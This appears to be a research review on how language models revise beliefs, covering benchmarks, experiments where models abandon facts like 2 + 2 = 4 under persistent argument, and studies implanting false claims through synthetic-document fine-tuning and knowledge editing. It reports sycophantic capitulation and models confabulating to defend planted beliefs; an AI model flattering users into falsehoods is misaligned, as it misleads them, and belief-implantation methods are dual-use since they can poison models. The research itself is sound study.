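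Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models. GPT-4 Turbo kept its conclusion in 86.7 per cent of the cases where it should have, but withdrew it in only 16.8 per cent of the cases where that was correct. Its average of 51.7 per cent was among the best, though a model that never withdrew a conclusion would average 50 per cent by scoring 100 on the first kind of case and zero on the second. Models that withdrew conclusions more often tended to do worse at keeping them when they should, and asking models to reason step by step made little difference.

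The scoring is open to dispute. Models must say what "necessarily had to follow" if all the statements are true. In classical logic, the woman still has to study late in the library, because the first rule makes having an essay to finish sufficient and the statement about opening hours doesn't change that. The "correct" answer depends on reading the rule as holding only under normal conditions. Wilie and colleagues took that reading from human annotators and kept only the roughly 65 per cent of questions on which at least four out of five agreed. Belief-R therefore measures whether a model interprets everyday conditionals as most people do, and a model that fails may be taking the question literally.

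A model that reads literally would also do badly on Kim and Thorne's revision task. If it takes every rule to have no exceptions and every statement in the prompt to be true, it will say that one amphibian on land refutes the general fact, and that the woman will study in a library that may be shut. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo roughly fit this description. They seem too ready to give up a general belief in one test and too slow to qualify one in the other, but the same habit may explain both results.

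*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) avoids disputes about everyday language by using formal reasoning problems. A model answers a question, then answers it again after one premise is added or removed. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, fell from 67 per cent accuracy before the change to 47 per cent after it. When the right answer had changed, it repeated its old answer 60 per cent of the time. It was always right when a new premise supported the claim in question, and always wrong when a premise was removed or a new one defeated the claim. An even smaller version answered "uncertain" to everything after the change. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini fell only from 95 to 85 per cent. Dhanda tested each model on only 20 or 30 problems, so the differences between models are rough estimates.

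Belief-R and DeltaLogic both test the first of Quine's two claims, that beliefs are connected, by checking whether a model drops a conclusion when its support weakens or disappears. Neither makes the model choose between a general belief and a particular one, because in DeltaLogic the experimenter decides which premise to drop, and in Belief-R no premise needs to be dropped. A model could therefore get every item right without having any ranking among its beliefs. The tests also don't examine beliefs stored in the model's weights, except for the common sense it needs to see that people can't study in a closed library.

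### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Kim and Thorne's three tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. *From Evidence to Belief*, the follow-up from the same group, measured confidence and accuracy under different kinds of evidence but did not test the choice between core and peripheral beliefs. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* examines core beliefs in newer models, but through arguments with the models over many turns.

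*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) is the closest recent test of revision. It uses small theories built from the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes' products do. In 36 of its 336 tasks, an observation conflicts with one of the theory's predictions. The model has to add an exception that removes this prediction and leaves every other one intact, and a program checks the result. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 336 tasks. Across the six models tested, no valid exception removed a prediction it should have kept.

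The best current models can make a minimal revision when asked. But a simple program also solved every task, because exempting the one case that caused the problem is enough. The task also requires the model to preserve the other predictions, so the model doesn't have to decide whether the general rule deserves protection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all 336 tasks with one style of prompt but only 133 with another, and every failure came from breaking the rules for the form of the answer.

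A newer task, similar to argument generation, has the same limitation. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) asked 13 models to reconcile pairs of statements that seem to conflict, such as that Cassie hates coffee and that she buys it every day. One good answer is that she buys it for her colleagues. Another model judged whether each explanation was consistent with the first statement and made the second likely. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on about 62 per cent of 195 pairs, whether or not it reasoned at length first. GPT-4 had protected the hypothesis in 32.5 per cent of its conclusions, but Kim and Thorne hadn't told it to reconcile anything and scored its answers by a looser standard. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show whether newer models are more inclined to protect a general fact when they can choose.

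## Whether models keep basic facts under argument

Kim and Thorne gave models an observation to explain, so a model that gave up the general fact was at least responding to evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Anna Sokol, Marianna Ganapini and Nitesh Chawla argued with models about facts that almost nobody doubts, without giving any specific reason to think those facts false. They recorded whether the models stopped asserting the facts.

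### Five facts and twenty turns

The researchers chose five facts on which they thought other beliefs depend, and opened each conversation with a falsehood that contradicts one of them:

| Fact | Falsehood | What depends on the fact, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 5 | All counting and measurement |
| The Earth is round | The Earth is flat | Navigation, time zones and astronomy |
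| Evolution is true | Evolution is false | Modern biology and medicine |
| People landed on the Moon | The Apollo landing was fake | Much of the historical and scientific record |
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | Barcelona is the capital of Spain | What people know about where Spain's government sits |

The researchers considered the Madrid fact the most peripheral of the five. They judged the facts themselves and did not measure how much depended on each one in any particular model.

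The first test covered eight models available in October 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A repeat in February 2026 covered eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Conversations lasted up to twenty turns, with a new challenge every turn. Some challenges applied social pressure by presenting agreement as a matter of trust between the user and the model. Others were general sceptical arguments about whether a system that learned everything from text can know anything.

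A model failed a turn if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement about the fact. It did not fail if it admitted uncertainty but still asserted the fact, or if it discussed the falsehood as a hypothesis. The researchers held five separate conversations for each model and fact, and counted a turn as a failure if the model failed it in any of them.

This rule detects whether a failure can happen but not how often, because one failure in five conversations counts the same as five. If a model gives up the fact at a certain turn in one conversation out of ten, the chance of at least one failure in five independent conversations is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. The five conversations were probably not fully independent, because the researchers used settings that make a model's answers vary as little as possible. The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of the procedure. According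 to a figure caption, every conversation ran for all twenty turns, but according to the methods section, each conversation stopped at the first failure. Only the first procedure could show a model returning to the fact after giving it up.

Every model gave up at least one basic fact. The October models usually did so within three to eight turns, and social pressure was enough for all of them. Some of the newer models withstood social pressure, and a few stalled or refused to continue rather than drop the fact. They gave way later, to arguments about whether they can know anything and to criticism of how they were arguing. Typically, a model first conceded a general point, such as that its confidence only reflects patterns in its training text, then applied that point to the fact in question and withdrew the fact.

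When a model resisted the earlier challenges, the researchers tried other kinds, so the finding that every model failed partly reflects their persistence. A supplement to an earlier version of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted the challenges to all five facts.

### Should a core belief survive an argument one can't answer?

Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five facts did not function as core beliefs in these models, at least under the conditions they tested. Their argument has four steps:

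1. If much else depends on a belief, giving it up means revising all of that too.
2. So a believer who has to choose between a core belief and something they have just conceded in conversation should take back the concession, even if they can't find the flaw in the argument.
3. The models kept the concession and gave up the fact.
4. Therefore the facts were not core beliefs for those models.

Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, examines what David Lewis called Moorean facts, after G. E. Moore. A Moorean fact is something we know better than the premises of any philosophical argument against it. In terms of probability, if some premises together entail that a claim is false, the probability of the claim and the probability that all the premises are true can't add up to more than 1. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that 2 + 2 = 4 can therefore be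 at most 0.1 per cent sure that all the premises of a valid argument against it are true, even if she can't tell which premise is wrong.

But this defence relies on a belief's certainty, not its centrality. It works just as well for someone's belief that she had toast this morning, on which little else depends. So even if the models had kept all five facts, the test would not have shown that they did so because much else depends on those facts.

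The defence is also controversial. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes the idea that common-sense propositions are more plausible than philosophical claims. If the paper is right, a good enough argument can require people to give up a common-sense belief. Kelly himself asks when people are justified in resisting an apparently flawless argument and when they are simply being dogmatic.

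The sceptical arguments in this test were not good enough to require a model to give up the belief that 2 + 2 is 4. They aimed to show only that the model doesn't know the sum, not that the sum is wrong. A model can accept that and remain sure of the sum, just as a person who can't prove that her own reasoning is reliable still adds up her bills. The mistake is to move from "I can't show that I know this" to "I should stop asserting it". A model that has learned to assert only what it knows might do this without becoming any less sure of the sum.

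Sokol and colleagues also observe that when models gave way, none kept the fact while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. This is true by definition, because a model that did so would not have counted as giving way.

The results count most clearly against the idea that these facts are hinges for the models. The models kept asserting a fact while they could rebut the arguments against it and gave it up when they no longer could, whereas someone defending a hinge would not be weighing arguments at all. The results count less against a core in Quine's sense, because Quine thought people could give up core beliefs, though they would do so last.

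### Comparisons the test left out

Sokol and colleagues didn't test any clearly peripheral beliefs in the same conversations as the five basic facts, so their test can't show whether models give up peripheral beliefs sooner. It would not have detected, for example, a model that might have abandoned a footballer's birthplace after two turns and arithmetic after fifteen. They acknowledge this limitation. The five facts do differ in centrality, but the number of turns a model lasted is not a fair measure of how well it protected each one, because the test included only one fact per subject and the challenges depended on the model's replies.

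They also didn't test people, but they predict that people given the same script would more often keep the belief while admitting that they can't answer the argument. That seems likely for arithmetic, but people also say they agree just to end an argument, and they may be more inclined to do so when it lasts twenty turns.

The scoring combines suspending judgement, which is a contraction in AGM's terms, with asserting the falsehood, which is a revision. Only a model that asserts that the Earth is flat, rather than suspending judgement, has to explain time zones in some new way. The paper doesn't report how many failures were of each kind. One of its examples doesn't clearly fit either kind, because GPT-4o called accepting the user's claim about the Moon landing "reasonable" without asserting that the claim was true.

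Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, report how often models give way, and on what. They tested eight more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning switched off. In each conversation the user first asked a question neutrally and then pushed a particular answer for three turns. The table leaves out conversations in which the model had already agreed with that answer before the user pushed it:

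| Type of question | Conversations in which the model ended up agreeing |
|---|---|
| Easily checked facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where it takes at least four clues | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The low figure for facts is consistent with the finding that every model can fail, because Yang and colleagues counted how often models gave way, while Sokol and colleagues needed only one failure from each model. The users in Yang and colleagues' study also pressed a particular answer, usually adding a fallacy or an emotional appeal, and didn't argue about whether models can know anything. Some of the newer models in Sokol and colleagues' study resisted social pressure too, and gave way only to arguments about knowledge.

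The puzzles can stand in for the missing peripheral beliefs, since nothing else a model believes depends on which pet the Dane owns. On the harder puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5 per cent of conversations when they couldn't reliably solve the puzzle, but in only 3.5 per cent when they could. When models could solve a puzzle, they kept their answer almost as often as they kept basic facts, even though the answer had no wider consequences. This suggests that models keep basic facts under this kind of pressure because they can tell the user is wrong, regardless of how much depends on the facts.

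The comparison has two weaknesses. A model can work out a puzzle's answer again from the clues, but it can't work out the capital of Spain that way. And when models almost never abandon their answers, any difference between core and peripheral beliefs is hard to detect.

### Accommodation and belief change

A model that agrees that the Earth is flat may have changed its belief, or it may be accommodating the user. In accommodation, a speaker accepts a claim for the sake of the conversation but still believes the opposite. For example, a parent might accommodate a child by agreeing that there is a dragon under the bed. If the parent then took precautions against the dragon when the child wasn't there, that would be more than accommodation.

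Sokol and colleagues told the models not to agree merely hypothetically, and did not count answers that the models presented as hypothetical or accommodating. They accept that a model could still be pretending without saying so. For example, after GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, it explained how horizons, the disappearance of distant ships, and day and night would work on a flat Earth. Someone with connected beliefs who became convinced that the Earth is flat would have to revise their other beliefs in this way, but a novelist could write the same explanations without believing them.

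A model that gives in to an argument may be pretending to agree, or it may have changed its mind for the length of the conversation. It is better to test this by continuing the conversation with the reason to agree removed than by starting a new one, because in a new conversation the old answer will normally return either way.

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) checked models' answers separately from their replies to the user. They asked six older or smaller models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer in up to four messages. After each message they asked the question again, allowed only "yes" or "no", and left this exchange out of the continuing conversation. GPT-4o mini avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one on 84.0 per cent of the general questions, but on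 only 42.9 per cent of the medical ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, the figures were 4.3 and 1.5 per cent.

So the switches weren't confined to polite replies. But the persuasive messages were still in the context, and unlike the challenges in Sokol and colleagues' test, they included false evidence about the question itself. If a model has low confidence in a medical finding, it may be reasonable for it to change its answer after reading contrary statistics, even made-up ones. Answers that models initially gave with less confidence were easier to overturn, as a Bayesian would expect. Huang and colleagues also found that asking models to state their confidence made them less resistant, on average, in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, although psychologists have found that people become more resistant when they express an attitude repeatedly.

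Two models that give way about equally often can differ in whether they later return to the right answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) first checked that a model could answer a factual question in two different wordings, then pressed it to accept a wrong answer. A small DeepSeek model gave way on 92.5 per cent of such questions, and Llama 3.2 3B on 95.8 per cent. When asked again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model gave the right answer in all 62 cases, while the Llama model did so in only 24 of 300. The DeepSeek model seems to have gone along with the wrong answers only briefly. The Llama model's false answers lasted longer, though not every later failure repeated the false answer, since models in this study sometimes hedged or declined to answer.

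In a more controlled comparison, Dutta and colleagues took 46 of the Llama model's lapses and told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. It answered correctly in 16 cases with the whole argument in the context, and in 42 when they replaced the argument with the original question and a neutral reply.

If a model agrees only to please the user, it should stop agreeing once the user takes the claim back. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested seven openly available models on two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions, giving 14 combinations of model and question set. After pushing a wrong answer, the user withdrew it or asked the model to ignore it. Shnaidman then compared the model's answers with those it gave without pressure. Retractions and similar instructions fully restored the original behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations.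 Deleting the pressure from the context restored it in all 14.

Politeness does not explain the effect well, because the effect persists after the user retracts. But it was easy to reverse. When Shnaidman kept the pressure in place and added trustworthy evidence for the right answer, average accuracy rose from 36.8 to 92.9 per cent. The models seem to have treated the user's insistence as a kind of evidence and dropped it when they had better evidence, which is neither pure accommodation nor a lasting change of belief.

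Researchers could also look for a change in a model's activations when it gives way, as Sokol and colleagues suggest, but the results would need careful interpretation. Lampinen and colleagues found that a probe came to class true answers as false over some conversations. They also replayed a scripted debate in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the probe's classification switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these switches as role-play, since nobody changes their mind that often. A similar switch when a model agreed that the Earth is flat would therefore not show that it had come to believe this.

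### Protection without centrality

Sokol and colleagues expected a believer to defend a core belief by rejecting or explaining away whatever conflicts with it. Models sometimes defend peripheral beliefs this way too. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) planted false beliefs in reasoning models about what the user had just asked for. Such beliefs are peripheral because hardly anything a model has learned about the world depends on what one user requested. The models usually kept these beliefs even when the prompt contradicted them, sometimes by supposing that the user had made a mistake, which Chinn and Brewer would call reinterpreting the data.

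A defender of the test could point out that the request is central within the conversation, because the model's whole answer depends on it. But by that standard, every instruction would be a core belief for as long as the conversation lasts.

Instructions and training can also make a model stand firm without changing how its beliefs depend on one another. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini resisted persuasion 60.1 per cent of the time on questions where the models had earlier proved persuadable. An instruction to maintain correct answers raised this to 95.0 per cent. Fine-tuning on 400 examples of resisting persuasion raised it to 98.6 per cent, though the same fine-tuning barely helped the two Llama models. A future model that never gave up 2 + 2 = 4 might therefore have learned only to stand firm in arguments. Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether its resistance extends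 to facts and kinds of pressure that its training did not cover. The check would also have to include facts on which little depends, because a model that defended those equally firmly would not have a distinct core of beliefs.

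## Whether connected and frequent facts are harder to dislodge

Holism predicts that a fact is harder to dislodge when related facts are also firmly believed than when it is isolated. Suppose someone insists that your friend grew up in Norway, not Sweden. If you have met her parents in Gothenburg and heard stories about her Swedish school, you would have to explain all of that away. If you only remember that she once mentioned Sweden, you might well give in. Researchers have found a similar pattern in language models, but the facts with this kind of support also tend to be famous.

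### A score for a fact's neighbourhood

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they told the model that several other AI agents had all given the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when told that six other agents had named Palis.

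For their main test, Xu and colleagues collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time, divided equally between natural science, the arts, social science and sport. A DeepSeek model wrote questions about neighbouring facts, and other models and three human experts checked the questions. Each fact had 7.84 neighbours on average. Some questions ask about an attribute of the correct answer, some about something that must be true given that answer, and some ask the model to pick out the answer by a different attribute.

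The score for a fact with m neighbours is

S = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where each p is the proportion of attempts in which the model answers that question correctly. The second factor is the geometric mean of the neighbours' accuracies. Suppose a model always gets the target right and has accuracies of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.5 on four neighbours. The product of the four is 0.4, its fourth root is about 0.80, and the score is therefore about 0.80. If the model always got the last neighbour wrong, the score would be zero, however well it knew the other three.

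Xu and colleagues then took only the targets that a model had answered correctly every time, and compared the 35 per cent with the highest scores with the 35 per cent with the lowest. They put two kinds of pressure on the models. In one, another agent either gave a wrong answer or mentioned true facts about a wrong candidate. In the other, similar material came from a named type of source, such as a blog or a scientific journal. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model lost:

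| Model | Agents, strong neighbourhood | Agents, weak neighbourhood | Sources, strong neighbourhood | Sources, weak neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

The difference is consistent and also appeared in Qwen2.5 models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When Xu and colleagues increased the pressure on Qwen3-30B until every other agent gave the wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 81 per cent for facts with strong neighbourhoods and 62 per cent for those with weak ones. Both figures are far above the 33.8 per cent in the pilot, which used the same model and also made the other agents unanimous. The size of the fall evidently depends a lot on the details of the test, so the gap between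 the two groups of facts is more informative than any single figure.

Choosing only facts with perfect records was meant to make certainty equal in both groups, but it does so only roughly. A model that answers correctly 98 per cent of the time has a 55 per cent chance of being right 30 times in a row (0.98³⁰). The facts with weak neighbourhoods could therefore have been slightly less certain to begin with.

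### Support and dependence

One of Xu and colleagues' examples looks like holism. They asked the model in which city in Waldo County, Maine, the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began. It always answered Belfast, which is correct, but when they asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. After they gave it a text stating that, according to verified records, Burnham Junction is in Waldo County, it changed its answer to Burnham Junction. The model lacked a belief that would have supported the right answer, and it accepted an alternative that seemed to fit the question better.

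But here the neighbour supports the fact, whereas a fact is central when other beliefs depend on it. Belfast's location supports the belief that the railway began there, but if the railway had begun somewhere else, Belfast would still be in Waldo County. Most of the neighbours are like this, because the question writer had to base them on attributes of the correct answer. If Viana had never been vice-president, his nationality and his mathematics would be the same. A fact can therefore have a perfect score even if a person could give it up and change almost none of their other beliefs.

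Two of Xu and colleagues' checks suggest that the score measures how much a model knows about a subject in general. The strong group still did better when they calculated the scores from a random fifth of the neighbours, or about two per fact. Doubling the weight of the neighbours that are supposed to follow from the answer also made little difference. If particular links between facts were protecting the target, the choice of neighbours should matter more. This is only a hint, since both checks were meant to show that the score is reliable.

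Xu and colleagues also tried to make facts more robust through training. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B didn't know and trained it to give the same answer whatever text came first, using both passages about neighbouring facts and unrelated web pages. Under pressure, the model then answered 60.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 33.4 per cent after the better of two ordinary kinds of training. But because this training directly taught the model to keep its answer when the context changed, the result doesn't show that learning the neighbouring facts made the 100 facts harder to dislodge.

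### Popularity as a rival explanation

Models usually learn more about famous things, so a famous fact will tend to have a strong neighbourhood. Xu and colleagues had a DeepSeek model rate each fact's popularity from 1 to 10. The median was about 7 for facts with strong neighbourhoods and about 4 for facts with weak ones. The facts with weak neighbourhoods were also harder. Xu and colleagues don't compare facts that are equally popular and equally difficult.

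A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that pressure costs a model 15 per cent of its accuracy on popular facts and 35 per cent on obscure ones, whatever their neighbours. If 85 per cent of the strong group and 30 per cent of the weak group are popular, the expected losses are:

- **Strong group:** 0.85 × 15 + 0.15 × 35 = 18 per cent
- **Weak group:** 0.30 × 15 + 0.70 × 35 = 29 per cent

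These are close to the real figures for Qwen3-30B, even though neighbours have no effect at all in the example.

Popular facts seem harder to dislodge in some tests. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. When a contradicting sentence came before the question, the models nearly always followed it (99.1 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6), and popularity made almost no difference in four of the five. Popular facts held up better in all five models when the model gave its own answer first and was then told that a new source disagreed. Llama 4 Maverick switched to the new source's answer 84.6 per cent of the time for the least popular facts and 53.8 per cent for the most popular.

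Jeripity Venkata treats page views as a measure of a model's certainty, so the experiment can't separate the effects of popularity and certainty. Some of the answers about obscure films may have been little better than guesses, which it would be reasonable to drop.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found a less consistent pattern. They gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models still gave the right answer more often when the country's name was more common in ordinary text. Others, including Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, did not show this effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that general word counts may be a poor guide to these models' training text.

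This is some evidence that popularity alone doesn't explain Xu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-30B. The evidence is fairly weak, because even the less familiar capitals are much better known than the origin of a railway in Maine. Wording also mattered. Replacing the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" made a 95-percentage-point difference to how often Qwen3-14B kept the right answer.

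How changeable a fact is may also affect how hard it is to dislodge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are disputed, and that changeability predicted this better than popularity did. Xu and colleagues left out facts that change over time, so changeability probably doesn't explain their results, but a study that included such facts would have to account for it.

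### Counting what a model has read

Page views and popularity ratings only estimate how often a fact appears in a model's training data. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained their own models on English Wikipedia and labelled the mentions of people, places and other entities, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They could therefore directly count the passages that mention, say, both France and Paris. This count was a better predictor than page views of whether a model had learned a fact.

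The researchers tracked a one-billion-parameter model through six passes over its training text. At intervals, they gave it a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" and had it complete "The capital of France is". Early in training, the model repeated the false answer between 58 and 78 per cent of the time. After about one pass, facts whose subject and true answer had often appeared together became hard to override. Facts whose subject and answer had rarely done so stayed easier to override, although they became harder, then easier, then harder again as training continued.

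The model also accepted a false answer less readily if that answer had often appeared with the subject. This is surprising because, if frequency only made words more likely to come up, it should be easier to get a model to say "Rome" about France than to name a place it has rarely seen mentioned with France. Perhaps the model had already learned how France and Rome are related, so the false statement conflicted with more of what it had learned. That would be a sign that its beliefs are connected, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

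"Strongly associated" in this study means that two names often appear together. It doesn't mean that other beliefs depend on the fact.

Even in these small models, frequency doesn't fully determine which facts are learned and retained. The model forgot some facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer. Facts on which its answers had switched between right and wrong during training were easier to override at the end. This need not conflict with the finding that changeable facts are harder to override, because a fact can change in the world without the model's answers switching during training, and vice versa.

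### Rare words and implausible claims

Later training can also dislodge a fact. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used knowledge editing to change facts in several models, then fine-tuned the models on other material. In one case, GPT-J, an older open model, lost a quarter of its successful edits. Reading through examples, the researchers noticed that the edits that survived often had common words as their new answers, such as "English" or "piano", while the lost ones tended to involve rarer terms, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi.

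They didn't test this pattern statistically, and their examples of lost edits also include "Poland" and "Philadelphia". The pattern also concerns common words rather than common facts. One edit made GPT-J give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. GPT-J's training data presumably contained the word "English" very often, but hardly ever as her mother tongue. A model may keep such an edit because it tends to produce common words. When an edit disappeared, the model often gave another common answer instead of returning to the original one. For example, one model's answer changed from the edited "Philadelphia" to "London", although its original answer had been "Paris".

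In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) studied how well a new claim fits with what a model already believes. They told two small models how many of their ten peers had accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, then asked whether the models accepted it too. They measured how many peers it took to make acceptance as likely as rejection. For a plausible temperature, one model needed 3 peers if they were experts and about 9.4 if they were unreliable. A forecast of 22°C needed more support if the prompt had mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap.

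Banerjee and Moghaddas combined three levels each of plausibility, reliability and the model's assigned personality. A single dimension accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the number of peers needed, and they interpret it as coherence with prior beliefs. The figure is less impressive because they arranged the 27 results in three rows, which allowed at most three dimensions. A Bayesian would also expect a single dimension, since plausibility and reliable witnesses both make a claim more probable. An assigned personality that makes the model ignore its peers is even harder to describe as coherence.

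The experiment shows that changing one belief can affect whether a model accepts another, which supports the idea that its beliefs are connected. But it provides little evidence about core beliefs, because hardly any other beliefs depend on tomorrow's temperature. Banerjee and Moghaddas warn that the results may not apply to factual beliefs or to groups of claims.

### Separating frequency from dependence

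Researchers could make some progress by comparing strong and weak neighbourhoods among Xu and colleagues' existing facts, matched for popularity and difficulty, just as Dies and colleagues compared beliefs of equal probability. To match popularity, they could use the two measures in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024), a subject's page views and its number of links in Wikidata, a public database of facts. But links in a database don't show what a model's beliefs depend on.

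A more direct measure would be to tell the model that a target fact is false and count how many of its answers about the neighbours change. For the railway in Maine, probably almost none should change. A researcher could then check whether facts with higher counts are harder to dislodge when popularity and certainty are equal.

Training a small model on text about an invented world would separate frequency from dependence more cleanly. Suppose the text describes a country with 400 villages. Every village uses either the blue or the red calendar, and every village church has either a blue or a red door. The text states each village's calendar and door colour 20 times each for half of the villages and 200 times each for the other half. It also contains rules that link a village's calendar, but not its door colour, to other facts about the village. Villages with the blue calendar hold their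 market on the ninth day, close their schools in spring and collect taxes in autumn, while those with the red calendar do all this at other times.

The text must not state the market day of any village used in the test. A statement that the village of Tarn holds its market on the ninth would be further evidence that Tarn uses the blue calendar, and that evidence could explain any extra firmness. The model should learn the rules from other villages and infer Tarn's market day.

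The design needs two more controls. Half of the villages at each frequency should have ten extra facts, such as the name of the river or the mayor, that don't depend on the calendar or the door. These facts resemble most of the neighbours in Xu and colleagues' study, and they would show whether familiarity with a village is enough to protect beliefs about it. The researcher should also train a second model on a version of the text where the rules concern doors and nothing follows from calendars. If beliefs about calendars are harder to dislodge in one version and beliefs about doors in the other, the words themselves can't be the reason.

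Before trying to change the model's beliefs, the researcher has to check that it changes its answer about Tarn's market day when it learns that Tarn has switched calendars. To match calendars and doors for certainty, the researcher should use the probabilities the model gives to "blue" and "red", since the model can answer correctly in all 30 attempts on two facts and still be more certain of one.

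The model then states Tarn's calendar and reads a growing number of reports that contradict it. As in Banerjee and Moghaddas's study, the researcher measures how many reports it takes before the model is as likely to change its answer as to keep it. The model needs to answer first because Jeripity Venkata found that models otherwise follow almost any contradicting statement. The researcher should also ask the question in several ways, because the wording greatly affected Fouilhé and colleagues' results.

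Having only two colours avoids a problem that *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes in studies of contradictory training data. Suppose the right answer appears half the time in the training data and five wrong answers split the other half equally. A model that simply copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.1, so it seems to favour the truth. With only one wrong answer, the same model would give both answers a probability of 0.5 and favour neither.

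Suppose the model abandons a belief about a door's colour after four contrary reports if the text stated the colour 20 times, and after seven if the text stated it 200 times. If only frequency protects beliefs, the figures for calendars should be the same. If a belief is also harder to dislodge when other beliefs depend on it, the calendar figures should be higher, perhaps six and nine. The model should then need fewer reports to accept that Tarn uses a green calendar with all the same dates as the blue one than to accept the red calendar, because almost nothing else would have to change.

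If the model gave up beliefs about calendars as easily as beliefs about doors, the reason might be that it accepted that Tarn uses the red calendar without working out what that implies for markets, schools and taxes. To check this, the researcher could repeat the test and have the model list everything that would change before it decides. As a control, the model would instead write a list of equal length about something irrelevant. If only the list of consequences made the model more resistant, then having other beliefs depend on a belief would protect it only when the model had worked out what giving it up would involve.

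## What happens when training changes a belief

Arguments in a conversation don't change a model's weights, but fine-tuning does, and it can replace the facts stored in them. Kim and Thorne tried this on GPT-2 with single sentences. A newer method replaces facts much more thoroughly and works in much larger models. Researchers have used it to test whether some facts resist training, and whether a model that acquires a new belief also revises the beliefs that depend on it.

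### Implanting 24 false claims

Synthetic document fine-tuning starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true, including the claim's consequences and the evidence for it. A language model then writes thousands of documents, such as textbook chapters and news articles, as if the description were true. Researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents.

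Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B. For comparison, they also implanted each claim in two quicker ways. One was asserting it in the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions Claude had written. The other was AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method that changes a small part of the network so that it links a subject to a new answer, such as linking the best temperature for baking a cake to 450°F instead of 350°F.

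They sorted 24 false claims into four classes by how plausible a model would find them:

| Class | Claims | Examples | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance; professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Basic or very familiar knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Knowledge that takes some expertise |
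| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of one recent event |
| After the training cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing the model has read |

Slocum and colleagues tested generality with tasks to which the implanted claim was only indirectly relevant. They asked the model that had learned about hot ovens to write software for a smart oven, to advise on safety in commercial bakeries, and to estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another model judged whether each answer was consistent with the false claim or with the truth. Claims implanted by prompting or by synthetic documents usually affected the answers, though egregious claims had less effect in practical tasks. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without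 changing the rest of the model's beliefs.

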